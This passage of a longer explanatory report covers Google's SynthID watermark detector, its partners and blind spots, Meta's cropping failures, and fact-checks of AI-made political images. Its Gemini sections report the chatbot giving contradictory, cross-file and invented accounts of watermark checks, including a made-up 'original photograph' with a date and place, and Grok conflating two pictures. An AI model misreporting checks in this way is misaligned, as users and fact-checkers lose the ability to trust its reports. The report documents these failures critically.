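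SynthID Detector checks each upload for the marks of all the companies it covers, and the payload can show which company's mark is present. The site is most useful for Apple's pictures, since neither Gemini nor OpenAI's page is meant to recognise them.

After a negative result, a company's own page can still be useful. If a picture might have come from ChatGPT, OpenAI's page is worth trying because it might find a signed record. That is a different signal, so checking for it can add information that uploading the same file to synthid.com again would not.

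### A partner's mark on a fake photograph

A fact check from September 2026 shows how a partner's watermark can help. Social media users were sharing a picture of Shabana Mahmood, the British home secretary, in a green coat and a keffiyeh worn as a hijab. The keffiyeh is a patterned scarf associated with Palestinian identity. The Facebook version included a quotation in which she supposedly said she put Islam first in everything.

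Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* reported that the picture had a SynthID watermark showing it was "generated with OpenAI tools". Gemini's check would not have recognised that watermark, because it came from OpenAI.

Full Fact also found what appears to be the source, a genuine photograph that an Associated Press photographer took as Mahmood left 10 Downing Street on 10 February, in which she has no head covering or green coat. Comparing the two pictures showed which parts had been falsified, which the watermark could not show. "Generated" was a loose description, because the picture was an edited photograph of Mahmood actually leaving Downing Street.

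An image check could not establish whether the quotation was real, so that needed separate research. Full Fact found no evidence that Mahmood had said those words, but found a 2024 interview in which Mahmood called faith "the absolute driver of everything that I do".

In this case the watermark quickly provided specific evidence that an AI tool had been used, and the original photograph confirmed that the picture was fake. If the faker had used a tool outside the scheme, the original would still have exposed the picture, but Full Fact would have had to find the original without that early clue.

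### What the detector leaves out

Rijo reports that the site carries the warning "This is not a general AI detector". Several large sources of AI media are outside the scheme.

Meta and ByteDance have their own watermarks (Meta's is called Content Seal), so a picture from either company can have a watermark that Google's site can't read. ByteDance launched a preview of its own detector in the summer of 2026. According to EBU Spotlight, it covers images and videos from TikTok, the video editor CapCut and three other ByteDance apps, and looks for both C2PA metadata and invisible watermarks.

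The list of partners that Google DeepMind published in October does not include Midjourney, a popular image generator, or xAI, the company behind Grok.

It is unclear whether the detector recognises audio from ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. In May, Google named ElevenLabs, along with OpenAI and Kakao, as a company that was bringing SynthID to more of its content. But ElevenLabs is missing from the October list, and Google has not explained why. Until it does, a "not detected" result on a suspicious voice recording is weak evidence that ElevenLabs' tools were not used to make it.

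Open-weight models are a more lasting problem. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download a model and run it on their own computer. Stable Diffusion and Flux are well-known image models of this kind, and neither developer is on Google's list. Even if a developer joined, people running the model themselves could leave out the watermark, because SynthID is added in a separate step after generation. Copies already downloaded would also remain without that step.

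Nvidia is a SynthID partner, but some videos made with its Cosmos models may not carry the watermark. Nvidia announced SynthID for the Cosmos service that it hosts on its own website. In the same announcement, it made two of the models, Cosmos Predict and Cosmos Transfer, openly available for download, and videos made with downloaded copies may have no mark.

The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* argues that many toolmakers have little incentive to adopt provenance standards, and that OpenAI's measures don't cover images made with those companies' tools. This is a serious limit, because someone who plans to deceive can pick a tool that leaves no mark. The scheme will still catch people who don't know about the watermark or don't bother to avoid it, as the Mahmood picture shows, but it probably misses a larger share of deliberate fakes than of AI pictures in general.

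In May, Google launched a separate service for businesses, the AI Content Detection API, with a group of trusted partners. It is meant to identify content from Google and from "other popular models". The public site does not have this function.

### Meta's separate checker

Meta, Google and OpenAI all sit on the steering committee of the C2PA coalition and share a standard for signed records, but Meta uses a different watermark, Content Seal. When Meta launched its Muse Image model in July 2026, it put Content Seal in every image and opened a preview of its own checking page. Yildirim (2026), in *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds*, quotes Meta's claim that the watermark would survive when a picture was "cropped, compressed, resized, or screenshotted".

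Reuters tested the claim about cropping within days. Vyas and Davis (2026) report in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped* that Meta's checker verified all 40 images the news agency had made with Muse Image. After Reuters cropped the images to between about a third and a half of their original size, the checker failed to verify 22 of them (55%).

Because Reuters used the same images in both rounds, the crop is the obvious cause of the failures. The sample was small, so even if the 40 images were typical of Muse Image's output, the true failure rate for such crops could plausibly be from about 40% to 70%. Even 40% would be a poor result for an edit that Meta had specifically said the watermark would survive.

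Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that the watermark was designed to withstand common edits, but that heavy cropping might remove the signal. That explanation is reasonable, because cropping discards pixels that hold part of the mark. But a crop as heavy as Reuters' isn't unusual. Cutting a widescreen picture down to a full-height vertical one for a phone screen keeps only about 32% of it, slightly less than Reuters kept.

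Reuters did not test SynthID on the same crops, so the test doesn't show that SynthID is better. Reuters also tested only AI-made images, so the results don't show how often Meta's tool wrongly flags real ones.

Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Reuters that catching only 90% of cases would still be "a great leap from 0". That is a good argument for using watermarks, but at that rate a negative result would not prove that a picture is real.

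### What "not detected" is worth

The value of a negative result depends on what share of AI-made pictures have a mark the detector can read. As a hypothetical example, suppose people check 1,000 suspicious pictures, of which AI made 500. If 60% of the AI-made pictures have a readable mark, the detector identifies 300 and misses 200. Assuming no false positives, the other 500 pictures also get a negative result. Of the 700 pictures with a negative result, 200 (29%) are AI-made.

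If 90% of the AI-made pictures have a readable mark, the detector misses only 50, so 9% of the 550 pictures with clean results are AI-made.

In general, if a is the share of the checked pictures that are AI-made and r is the share of those with a readable mark, then:

share of clean pictures that are AI-made = a(1 − r) / (a(1 − r) + (1 − a))

The assumption that half the pictures are AI-made may be too high or too low for a given user. For comparison, Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that false AI-generated content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the organisation checks. That figure isn't a direct estimate for suspicious pictures, because fact-checkers also examine written and spoken claims. But it gives a second starting point:

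| AI-made pictures with a readable mark | Clean results that are AI-made, if half of all pictures are | If a quarter are |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 19% |
| 60% | 29% | 12% |
| 90% | 9% | 3% |

A negative result always lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made, but sometimes only slightly. In the top row, a picture with a 50% chance of being AI-made before the check still has a 41% chance after a negative result, so reading that result as "real" would be a mistake.

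The share of AI-made pictures with a readable mark depends on how many come from participating tools and how often the detector can still read the mark. If 75% come from participating tools and the mark is still readable in 80% of those, the overall share is 60%. A perfect detector would raise it only to 75%, and raising it further would require more partners. Even with a perfect detector, if half of the pictures checked were AI-made, 20% of those with no detected mark would be AI-made.

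Even with wide adoption, the detector would miss AI-made pictures that had lost their mark. Suppose every AI-made picture came from a participating tool, but all had been cropped and the mark survived in only 45%, as in the Reuters test of Meta's system. If half the pictures checked were AI-made, 35% of those in which the detector found no mark would be AI-made.

Nobody has published the real share for SynthID, but a user can sometimes make a better estimate for a particular picture. If someone claims to have made a picture with ChatGPT last week and supplies the original file, a missing watermark is good evidence against the claim.

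## The faked hospital photograph of Mitch McConnell

In July 2026 fact-checkers used SynthID to expose a widely shared fake photograph of Mitch McConnell, the senior US senator from Kentucky. It appeared to show him in great distress in a hospital bed, covered in tubes.

McConnell had gone into hospital on 14 June after a fall, and his office at first released few details. Know Your Meme's *2026 Mitch McConnell Death Conspiracy Theories* records a post on X from that day claiming that he had died of a brain aneurysm and that anyone who later appeared as McConnell would be "a double or a clone". The post had more than 315,000 views within a month. By early July the senator had been largely out of sight for three weeks, so a picture of him close to death seemed plausible to many people.

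*FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI* (Payne, 2026), a Lead Stories fact check, cites a 7 July post of the picture on X. In the caption, the poster promised McConnell to "tell you all about it when I see you aaaaagain". The caption reads more like a joke about his death than an attempt to pass the picture off as a news photograph, but the picture spread across X and Reddit and convinced many users.

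Snopes, an American fact-checking site, found a SynthID watermark in the picture and concluded that AI had generated it. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) dates that finding to Wednesday 8 July, one day after the post that Payne cites, so the fake had circulated for at least about a day. It may have been online longer, because the published accounts don't establish where it first appeared. They also don't include how many people saw it before the check.

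### What the watermark established

The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* called the case the system's first high-profile success. Google developed the watermark, but the picture came from OpenAI's tools. Payne uploaded the picture to OpenAI's checking page, which found OpenAI's SynthID mark.

Gemini recognises only Google's marks, so it would probably have missed the fake, and SynthID Detector was still closed to the public in July. A user therefore had to think of trying OpenAI's page.

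The timing was also lucky, because OpenAI had only begun adding the watermark to its images on 19 May, seven weeks before the post on X. The same picture made in early May would have had no watermark.

The watermark showed that an OpenAI tool had generated or edited the picture, but not whether it had generated the whole scene. Payne also looked for other evidence.

Some of the evidence that the photograph was fake was visible in the image. The tubes and wires blended together without clearly connecting to anything, the skin and gown looked waxy, the machines in the background had illogical shapes, and one hand was a blur. The blurred hand is weak evidence, since hands blur in real photographs, but the tubes are harder to blame on a poor camera.

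Payne also searched Google News and Yahoo News for reports of McConnell on life support and found none from a credible outlet. This matters because national media were following the senator's health closely, and a genuine photograph of him in that state would have been a major story. Together, the watermark, the flaws and the lack of coverage are strong evidence that the picture was fake.

The photograph was fake, but that did not show that McConnell was well. In its newsletter of 9 July, Snopes wrote only that the image "doesn't offer proof of his condition". Three days later McConnell, who had been ill enough to miss weeks of work, said in a statement that he had briefly lost consciousness in the fall, had developed pneumonia, and was now in a rehabilitation centre.

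### Why the case suited the tool

The person who made the picture used a generator that adds the watermark, and may not have known or cared that it did. Someone more careful could have avoided the watermark.

The watermark also survived as people took screenshots of the picture and reposted them, which isn't guaranteed. In a small test by eWeek, OpenAI's page recognised an original ChatGPT image but not a screenshot of it. The page may have identified the original from its metadata, which the screenshot lacked, and been unable to read the watermark in either copy. One image can't show how common such failures are. But if detection had failed in the same way for the McConnell picture, the fact-checkers would have had to rely on its visual flaws and the absence of news reports.

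A watermark could also help here because the question was whether the picture itself was fabricated. Many misleading pictures are real photographs with false captions. SynthID would not have helped if the post had used a genuine photograph of another elderly patient, or one of McConnell from an earlier illness.

### The real photograph that followed

On 12 July McConnell's office tried to end the speculation by releasing a photograph of him and his wife, Elaine Chao, in which he held a newspaper. Many people called this picture a fake too. Some said AI had made it, and others said it dated from 2023, when he had also been in hospital after a fall. One post making the 2023 claim had 5.2 million views within two days, according to Know Your Meme.

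McCullough (2026), in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, checked the photograph for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Google's and OpenAI's tools both found no sign of their companies' generators. A negative result could not settle the question, so McCullough needed several other kinds of evidence:

- Matthew Stamm, who researches multimedia forensics at Drexel University, analysed the pixels with a technique from his own laboratory and found no evidence of AI generation.
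- Hany Farid, co-founder of the detection company GetReal Security, had a team examine the faces, lighting and shading, with the same result.
- The newspaper was consistent with the sports page of that day's *Washington Post*, which counts against a date of 2023.
- McCullough found no trace of the photograph online before 12 July.

Even this did not prove the date. Stamm said there was no ironclad way to verify when someone took a photograph once it had been sent online, because sending it can change the metadata. A signed record from the camera might have helped, if the office had used a camera that makes one and published the original file.

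Critics pointed to the blurred newspaper text as a sign of AI. Stamm said the blur was a normal effect of distance, angle, resolution and the compression in every camera. One widely shared "close-up", used as proof that the photograph was AI-made, seemed to show garbled letters in sharp focus. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear*, found that the close-up was made with AI. Enlarging the real photograph only makes the blurred text bigger.

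The earlier debunking added to the confusion. Soap Central's *Jimmy Kimmel mocks Mitch McConnell hospital photo* quotes a reply in which Grok, the chatbot on X, called a photograph of McConnell fake and cited Snopes, blurry newspaper text and "OpenAI's SynthID watermark". Grok had apparently combined details of two pictures, since the newspaper appears in the real photograph and the watermark was in the fake. A watermark result applies to one file, but is easy to attach to the wrong picture when two similar ones are in the news.

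On 13 July a parody account on X posted more pictures of the senator, made with AI, as supposed proof that a disputed picture it had shared the day before was real. The post had more than two million views. Readers added a note saying that the image contained OpenAI's SynthID watermark, with a link to the page where anyone could check. Later viewers could read the correction beside the picture without having to find a fact-checker's article.

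On 18 July another X user shared a hospital picture in which two signs at the same door showed different room numbers, and claimed that McConnell's team had released it. Lead Stories' *NO EVIDENCE Mitch McConnell's Staff Posted Hospital Photo Containing Possible AI Glitches* (2026) addressed that claim. A watermark could not have settled it, because a watermark can identify the tool that made a picture but not who published it.

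### Routine use by fact-checkers

By the time of the McConnell picture, fact-checkers had been using SynthID for at least a year. In July 2025 a TikTok account posted a video that supposedly showed Israeli air strikes in Syria, with hashtags such as #RealFootage. EBU Spotlight's *Wave of AI videos falsely depict Israeli airstrikes in Syria* reports that Google's detector found the watermark in the video. Many commenters seem to have missed a small TikTok label indicating that the creator had marked it as AI-generated. A search for the news channel logo in the corner of the video found no match.

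Another early case also reached a large audience. Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared a post containing a picture of masked men with axes, supposedly in a Birmingham hospital, and asked "What happened here?" Full Fact's *Image of masked men carrying axes is not a real photo* reports that the organisation put the full image into Google Lens, an image search tool, and got the label "Made with Google AI". A Google spokesperson then confirmed the watermark. The Next Web's description of the McConnell case as a "first" is therefore debatable.

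In many checks the watermark is only one piece of evidence, and sometimes not the decisive one. In May 2026 social media users shared a picture of a vast crowd, claiming it showed the Unite the Kingdom march, a political demonstration in Britain on 16 May. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* (2026) reports that the picture had a SynthID watermark from Google's tools and had been online since at least February.

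The picture dates from February, so the caption placing it at a march in May is false. So is a rival claim that the crowd was at a Shakira concert in Brazil on 2 May. The watermark alone would have left some doubt, since someone could have used AI to retouch a real photograph of the march. But it also gave a reason to doubt that the picture showed a real crowd at all.

Checking when a video first appeared was still useful after the public site opened. In October, people shared a video of a mushroom cloud with false claims about Ukrainian military losses. Full Fact's *AI mushroom cloud video shared with false claims it shows Ukraine* (2026) found that the clip was AI-made and had been circulating since 2025. A video that was circulating before an event cannot show that event, even if the video has no readable watermark.

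A similar case involved three pictures of Katie Hopkins, a British media personality, in a hospital bed. Full Fact's *Fake pictures of Katie Hopkins in hospital shared online* found SynthID watermarks in all three. Two showed a large scar and the third a wound dressing, each in a different place. The captions claimed that Hopkins had shared the pictures, but none of them was on her accounts. The contradictions between the pictures would have been persuasive evidence that they were fake even without a watermark, although checking for one is much quicker.

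That speed partly explains why the check has become so common. In its members' newsletter of 16 August, Snopes (2026) told readers they would find SynthID in "practically all" of its stories debunking fake images, "because it's convenient". Snopes also advised against using it as a sole source. Older clues have become less useful. Garbled text, for example, was once a clear sign of AI, but newer models write much more accurately.

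### How often a watermark settles the matter

AI fakes are now a large part of fact-checkers' work. They made up nearly a quarter of the claims examined by Full Fact, a British organisation. Full Fact chose which claims to examine, so this share doesn't measure how much of the false material online is AI-made. Even if every AI fake had a readable mark, SynthID could expose fewer than one in four of the falsehoods that Full Fact handles. If 60% had one, it could expose about 15%.

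There seems to be no published figure for how often a watermark settles a fact-check. Snopes says its writers mention the tool in "practically all" of their stories about fake images, but that doesn't show how often the tool found a watermark or how often the verdict depended on one.

Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study with the University of Westminster, examined 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered misinformation from January 2025 to March 2026. It rated 94 of them as substantively false or misleading, and 46 as having real potential to contribute to specific harms such as unrest or fraud. These ratings concern the material's effects, not how anyone detected it. The sample also includes false statements by chatbots, which SynthID Detector can't check.

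Counting published successes would overstate the share of fakes that have a watermark, because those fakes are easier to expose and so more likely to be written about. Suppose 100 fake pictures are circulating and 30 have a readable mark. If fact-checkers expose all 30, plus 20 of the other 70 by slower methods, SynthID features in 30 of the 50 published debunkings, or 60%. Only 30% of the fakes had a mark, but the count leaves out the 50 that nobody exposed.

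A fairer test would use recent pictures that investigators had proved fake without using a watermark, for instance by finding the original photograph or getting the maker to admit it, and count how many of them the detector caught. The pictures in the Westminster study all date from before OpenAI adopted SynthID, so a test using them would probably underestimate how many fakes the detector can catch now.

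## Contradictory answers when a chatbot reports the result

Before the public site opened, most people who wanted to check a file for Google's watermark had to ask Gemini. They saw the chatbot's account of the result, not the result itself. If that account is wrong, there are at least four possible causes:

- The detector misreads the file.
- Gemini answers without running the detector.
- Gemini gives the detector's result for a different file.
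- Gemini adds a guess of its own.

Only the first of these is a fault in the detector, but a user who sees only Gemini's answer can't easily tell them apart. That answer can include guesses even when everything works as intended, because Google designed Gemini to add its own reasoning to the watermark check.

### A detector's result and a chatbot's report

Some of Gemini's answers stay close to the detector's output. When Google added video checks, it gave an example of a reply that reports a watermark in the audio between 10 and 20 seconds and none in the visuals, all of which a watermark detector could supply.

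Other answers contain details that no watermark detector could find. *Combatting AI with AI* (Danso and Shaban, 2026) describes checks by GhanaFact, a Ghanaian fact-checking organisation that had access to Google's early portal for testers. GhanaFact used the portal to check a picture that supposedly showed the arrest of Ken Ofori-Atta, a former finance minister. The portal reported SynthID in all or part of the picture, with very high confidence.

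Danso and Shaban used Gemini to check a picture of the Nigerian footballer Victor Osimhen proposing to an actress on the pitch. Gemini called the picture an AI-generated fabrication and cited distorted hands and garbled text on the stadium displays. The quoted passages don't mention a watermark. Gemini may have found one and left it out, found none and judged the picture by its appearance, or did not check for one.

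Danso and Shaban say Gemini gives the public "the same resource" as the portal. Both answers may well be right, but the portal's is based on a watermark, while Gemini's, as quoted, is closer to an AI classifier's output.

### The Intercept's three answers

In January 2026 Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong looking composed during her arrest. Less than an hour later the White House posted a picture on X of the same scene, in which Levy Armstrong was crying. *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide*, an article by the American news site The Intercept, describes how the site tried to find out whether someone had used Google's AI to add the tears.

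The Intercept's reporters uploaded three files to Gemini together: the White House picture saved from X, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's version. They asked whether SynthID detected that Google's AI had generated the image. Gemini answered that, based on SynthID's results, Google AI had likely generated or modified all or part of the White House picture and the cropped copy. It added that Noem's version appeared to be the original photograph. The Intercept published a story saying that the White House had posted a picture doctored with Google's AI.

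A few hours later a Google spokesperson told the reporters that the company couldn't reproduce the result, and asked for the exact files. The reporters sent them and tried again. This time Gemini's answer did not mention SynthID, although the question had named it. The answer called the White House picture "an authentic photograph" and described Levy Armstrong as "looking stoic", which fits only Noem's version.

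The reporters tried a third time less than an hour later. Gemini now cited a SynthID analysis and answered that the picture "was not made with Google AI", though someone might have used another company's AI.

Google did not explain the contradiction. Katelin Jabbari, a communications manager, said nobody at the company had been able to reproduce the first result, and Google repeatedly asked for the exact wording of the first question. The reporters hadn't kept it, but they described it and suggested that Google check its logs. Jabbari eventually replied, "Sorry, don't have anything for you."

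The picture was certainly altered. Besides the evidence of Noem's earlier photograph, Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who had been at the scene, said she was not crying. The White House didn't dispute the alteration, and a spokesperson replied that "the memes will continue". Gemini's second answer was therefore wrong. It is still unknown whether a Google tool altered the picture, so either the first answer or the third could be right.

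The Intercept considers whether the detector first reported a nonexistent watermark or later missed a real one. But a fixed decoder should always give the same file the same score. If the reporters uploaded the same file each time, the detector's answer should have changed only if Google had changed the software in those few hours or Gemini had processed the upload differently before checking it. It seems at least as likely that one of the two answers citing SynthID did not match any result from the detector.

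Google could not reproduce the first result, which is some evidence that the first answer was the wrong one. Google did not say whether its staff ran the detector directly or just asked Gemini again, which weakens this evidence. The matching result for the cropped copy adds little, since that copy came from the same picture and Gemini described both in a single reply.

The second answer probably involved a different failure. Gemini either didn't run the detector or left out the result, and its description suggests that it mixed up the two versions of the scene.

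Even the first answer went beyond what a watermark can show. Gemini wrote that someone had used Google's tools "to alter the subject's appearance". A watermark doesn't record what an edit changed, so Gemini presumably inferred this by comparing the White House picture with Noem's, which the reporters had also uploaded.

The third answer was too definite, because a missing watermark doesn't rule out Google's AI. Google makes the same mistake on its help page for Gemini users, where it says a negative result means that Google AI did not create or edit the file. Further down the page, Google warns that the watermark may be undetectable after many alterations.

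### Lead Stories finds a repeatable fault

In July 2026 the fact-checking site Lead Stories found a reproducible fault in Gemini. Schenk writes in *Warning* that he set up a test with files of known origin because Gemini had given contradictory answers about a video during a fact-check. He used Gemini to make a picture of a confused-looking robot and animate it as a short video. For comparison, he took a photograph of a confused-looking fact-checker with a phone and recorded a short clip of him.

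Schenk then opened four chats. In each one he uploaded a file, asked "Does this image/video have a SynthID watermark in it?", uploaded a second file and asked again. Every time, Gemini gave the same answer for the second file as for the first. The same thing happened in a fifth chat, where the first file was an image and the second a video.

| First file | Second file | Answer for both | Error on the second file |
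|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | AI picture | No watermark | Missed watermark |
| AI picture | Real photograph | Watermark | False alarm |
| AI video | Real video | Watermark | False alarm |
| Real video | AI video | No watermark | Missed watermark |
| Unmarked image | AI video | No watermark | Missed watermark |

The answers depended on the order of the files. Gemini gave the right answer about the robot picture when Schenk uploaded it first and the wrong answer when he uploaded it second, and the same was true of the other three files in the main test. The detector could evidently read these files, so a misreading is a very poor explanation for the errors. Several of Schenk's colleagues reproduced the pattern with different images and videos.

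Schenk calls the errors false positives and false negatives, and that is how they affect someone relying on Gemini's answer. But the detector may have correctly classified every file it received.

The test doesn't establish where the mix-up occurred. Gemini might have sent the first file to the detector again, or sent the second file and then returned the stored result for the first. It might also have ignored the new result and repeated what it had already written in the chat. After each question, a graphic briefly appeared showing that Gemini was contacting a detection tool. This suggests that Gemini did call the detector, but it doesn't show which file Gemini sent. Schenk suspected the trouble came from building the detector into a chatbot, which OpenAI had avoided by giving its own checker a separate page.

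Fact-checkers routinely compare two versions of a picture, and this fault would have given them a wrong result for one of them. A journalist who uploaded a fake with Google's watermark and then the original would have got a positive result for both, and might have concluded that the original was AI-made too. Uploading the original first would have produced a negative result for the fake.

Schenk reported the fault through Gemini's feedback tool, looked for a contact at Google, and advised readers to start a new chat for every file. On 16 July a Google representative wrote to Lead Stories that the company had "implemented a fix" and released it worldwide. Lead Stories tested Gemini again, and Schenk wrote in an update to the article two days later that the fault appeared to be gone.

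The fix doesn't correct answers people had already received. Schenk's article doesn't establish when the fault began, so any earlier result from a chat with more than one file is worth checking again.

The same fault probably doesn't explain The Intercept's contradictory answers. If the reporters stayed in one chat, the fault should have made Gemini repeat its first positive result. In a new chat, no earlier result would have carried over unless they had uploaded another file first. A related mix-up could still explain why the second answer described the wrong picture, but The Intercept's account isn't detailed enough to tell.

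### An invented original photograph

On the day the public site opened, the technology news site Gizmodo tested Gemini with a picture that Google's AI had generated from scratch. The picture shows Donald Trump and Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot (Novak, 2026, *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*).

Novak uploaded the picture to Gemini without asking a question. Gemini correctly replied that it was "artificially generated or edited", but wrongly said that Grimace had been "inserted" between the two men. It then described an original photograph without Grimace, supposedly taken in March 2024 at Trump's golf club in West Palm Beach, Florida.

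Novak couldn't find such a photograph. When he asked for it, Gemini linked him to a Facebook post of Trump and Paxton shaking hands, which led to a French-language HuffPost article that had no similar picture either. His article doesn't include a response from Google.

This is the clearest example of a chatbot adding a guess to the result. A positive SynthID result doesn't show whether AI made the whole picture or edited a real one. Gemini guessed wrong and gave a date and place to match.

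The invention also made the picture more misleading. Most people would guess without help that the mascot was fake, but someone who believed Gemini's reply would also have concluded that the golf outing really happened.

The test shows little about the detector. The passages of the reply that Novak quotes don't mention SynthID, and Novak hadn't asked about it. Gemini might have found the watermark, read the picture's Content Credentials, or judged the picture by its appearance. So its correct opening sentence is weak evidence that the watermark check worked, and the false story that followed isn't evidence that the check failed.

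Other chatbots are also unreliable at judging pictures. Novak had Grok make another version of the golf picture, then asked Grok from a different account whether it was AI-made. Grok said it almost certainly was, but suggested that Flux or Midjourney had made it. In an earlier test, Grok said a fake picture of Elon Musk at a White House state dinner was authentic, while Microsoft's Copilot said there wasn't enough evidence either way.

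### What the standalone site changes

SynthID Detector shows its result in fixed wording. Users don't have to work out whether a chatbot ran the check, and the result can't get mixed up with an earlier conversation. The site also doesn't invent a history for the picture. A software fault could still attach a result to the wrong upload, but the fault Schenk found depended on asking about several files in one chat.

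Fixed wording also makes contradictions easier to investigate. The Intercept and Google spent part of their exchange on how the reporters had phrased a question, but users don't write a question on the site. If the same file gets two different results there, the likely causes are a change to the detector or a fault in it. Google has already updated the detector once since the launch, so it helps to record the date of a check and keep the file.

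The site's answers still include some interpretation. When Novak uploaded the Grok version of the golf picture, the site reported no watermark and added that it was "unlikely" that a SynthID partner's AI had made the picture. It also warned that the picture might have come from a company outside the scheme, which it had. "Unlikely" is an inference from the missing watermark, and it would be too strong if heavy editing had removed the watermark. But the site gives the same inference and warning with every negative result, whereas Gemini writes a new explanation each time.

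People can also leave out part of a result when they repeat it. The image description in GadgetBond's *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone* (2026) gives the detector site's message about Google's raccoon video as "This media was made with Google AI", omitting "or edited". Readers would think AI had created the whole clip.

Showing the result directly doesn't make the detector more accurate. The site can still miss a watermark after heavy compression. It can also miss one in a photograph of a screen, as EBU Spotlight found with Google's earlier checks. If the politicians who posted the images that Full Fact checked were right that they hadn't used AI, the new site didn't prevent false alarms either.

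For the picture with Grimace, even a correct result from the site wouldn't have shown whether Trump and Paxton had ever posed on that golf course. But unlike Gemini, the site would have left that question unanswered, so a user would have known to look for other evidence.

### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have published a test of the same file in both Gemini and the standalone detector. Novak used both on launch day, but checked the Google-made picture in Gemini and a Grok-made one on the detector's site. Danso and Shaban also used different files for Gemini and the testers' portal.

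A good comparison would start, as Schenk did, with files of known origin. The marked files would have to come from Google's tools, because Gemini doesn't recognise watermarks from Google's partners. The tester would upload each file to the site and to Gemini, using a new chat for every Gemini check, and then repeat the Gemini checks with several files in one chat. If the site was right and Gemini wrong, the cause would probably be how Gemini handled the result. If both were wrong about the same file, the most likely cause would be the detector. The comparison would not be conclusive unless Google confirmed that both services used the same detector version and threshold.

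The test would also need many repetitions, because a fault like the one in January may be rare. Google limits each Gemini user to about 10 image checks in 24 hours. If Gemini misreported one check in 20 at random, someone who used all 10 would have about a 60% chance of seeing no error (0.95^10). A few correct answers are therefore poor evidence that Gemini reports results reliably.

The White House picture would be useful to include. If the site finds Google's watermark in it, Gemini's first answer in January was probably right and its third was probably wrong. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because Google may have changed the detector since then.

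## Politicians' photographs flagged as AI

On 21 October 2026, two weeks after SynthID Detector opened to the public, Full Fact published an investigation into its results. The detector had reported that five images shared by politicians were "made or edited" with AI. The people who had posted them denied this, and Full Fact described the images as "apparently real". Google updated the detector after the investigation.

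Full Fact discloses in *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* that it has received money from Google and Google's charitable foundation, and says its funders have no control over what it publishes. Any influence from the money would presumably have made Full Fact gentler with Google, so the funding is no reason to doubt a finding that embarrassed the company.

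The denials alone don't prove the detector was wrong. A politician accused of posting a fake has a motive to deny it, and an honest one may not know how a phone, press officer or photographer altered the picture.

Google's update is some evidence of a fault. If all five files had a real watermark and the site had read it correctly, Google would have had little to fix except the wording. But Google may have raised the threshold, retrained the decoder or only changed the wording, and changing only the wording would not affect the error rate.

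The site could flag a real photograph for three main reasons. The best evidence of which one applies is the original camera file, together with the file the politician posted.

| What happened | Camera original | Posted file |
|---|---|---|
| The detector made a mistake | No watermark | No watermark, but flagged |
| Someone edited the photo with an AI tool before it was posted | No watermark | Watermark |
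| A stranger altered a copy after it was posted | No watermark | No watermark; only the copy has one |

Uploading both files to the site would separate the last row from the other two, because the politician's own file would come back clean. The first two rows are harder to separate, because a flagged post and a clean original could mean either that an AI tool added a watermark or that ordinary editing and compression caused a false detection. Someone would then have to compare the two pictures closely for changes that only an AI tool is likely to have made.

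### A mistake by the detector

Google admits that false positives happen, but well-documented examples are scarce. In one possible example from before the public site opened, Berg (2026) told Google in *Novel Vulnerability Report* that Gemini had wrongly flagged one of his photographs. He had taken it with a Canon camera in RAW, a format that stores the sensor's data with little processing, and edited it in Adobe Lightroom. He adjusted the exposure and used masks, which limit an adjustment to part of the picture, but he did not use generative AI. Gemini replied, "Most or all of this image was edited or generated with Google AI."

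A signed Adobe record in the picture's file listed Berg's edits and supported his denial. He also offered Google the RAW file. The record was still valid, so probably no one ran the finished picture through another tool.

The result may be unreliable because it came from Gemini. Five months later, Lead Stories (2026) showed that the chatbot could give a new file the result from an earlier one. Berg describes a working session with Gemini, so if the fault already existed in February, an earlier upload in the same chat might have caused the answer. Checking the photograph on synthid.com would remove that doubt, although finding no watermark now wouldn't show what the detector found in February.

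Berg says that sharp textures, such as beards and fabric, combined with the edges of his masks to look like traces of AI. He presents this as something he discovered in the chat, but a chatbot's explanation of a separate detector's result is poor evidence. The explanation also fits an AI classifier better than a watermark detector. An unusual texture could still fool SynthID's decoder, but Berg didn't test this, for example by exporting the same photograph with and without the masks.

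He also proposed that when SynthID flags a photograph, the system should check the signed record and count a documented history of ordinary editing in the photographer's favour. Google's programme for reporting AI vulnerabilities rejected the proposal. It would help only people whose files still have their records, which excludes most pictures saved from social media. The check seems sensible for files that do have them, and professional photographers have a good deal to lose from a wrong label. Berg points out that picture agencies might reject flagged work or pay less for it.

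### Editing tools that add the watermark

A real photograph can also get a genuine watermark from an editing tool. Google announced in *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) that Google Photos would start watermarking pictures edited with Reimagine, which changes part of a photograph according to a written description. Photographs partly edited with Reimagine had no such mark before then, according to Android Central's *Google Photos will soon watermark Magic Editor creations with SynthID*. A photograph edited this way in January 2025 should therefore get a negative result today, while one edited the same way a month later could get a positive result.

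Google warns that some Reimagine edits may be too small for SynthID to label and detect, such as changing the colour of a small flower in the background. This example doesn't establish a minimum size, such as 5% of the picture. Detection probably depends on the texture of the edited area as well as its size.

The flower example suggests that, in Reimagine, the strength of the signal depends on how much of the picture changes. Other tools may work differently. An image generator can redraw the whole picture when asked for a small change, and the watermark would then cover parts the user never meant to alter. In those cases, the size of the requested change doesn't reliably predict whether the detector will flag the result.

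This could explain some of the five images. A press officer might ask ChatGPT to brighten a dull photograph, or use Reimagine to tidy a background, without thinking of it as "using AI". The politician could then deny in good faith that AI was used. Apple's editing tools are a less likely cause, because the first reports that iOS 27.2 would mark edited photographs came only in late October.

### An edit by someone else

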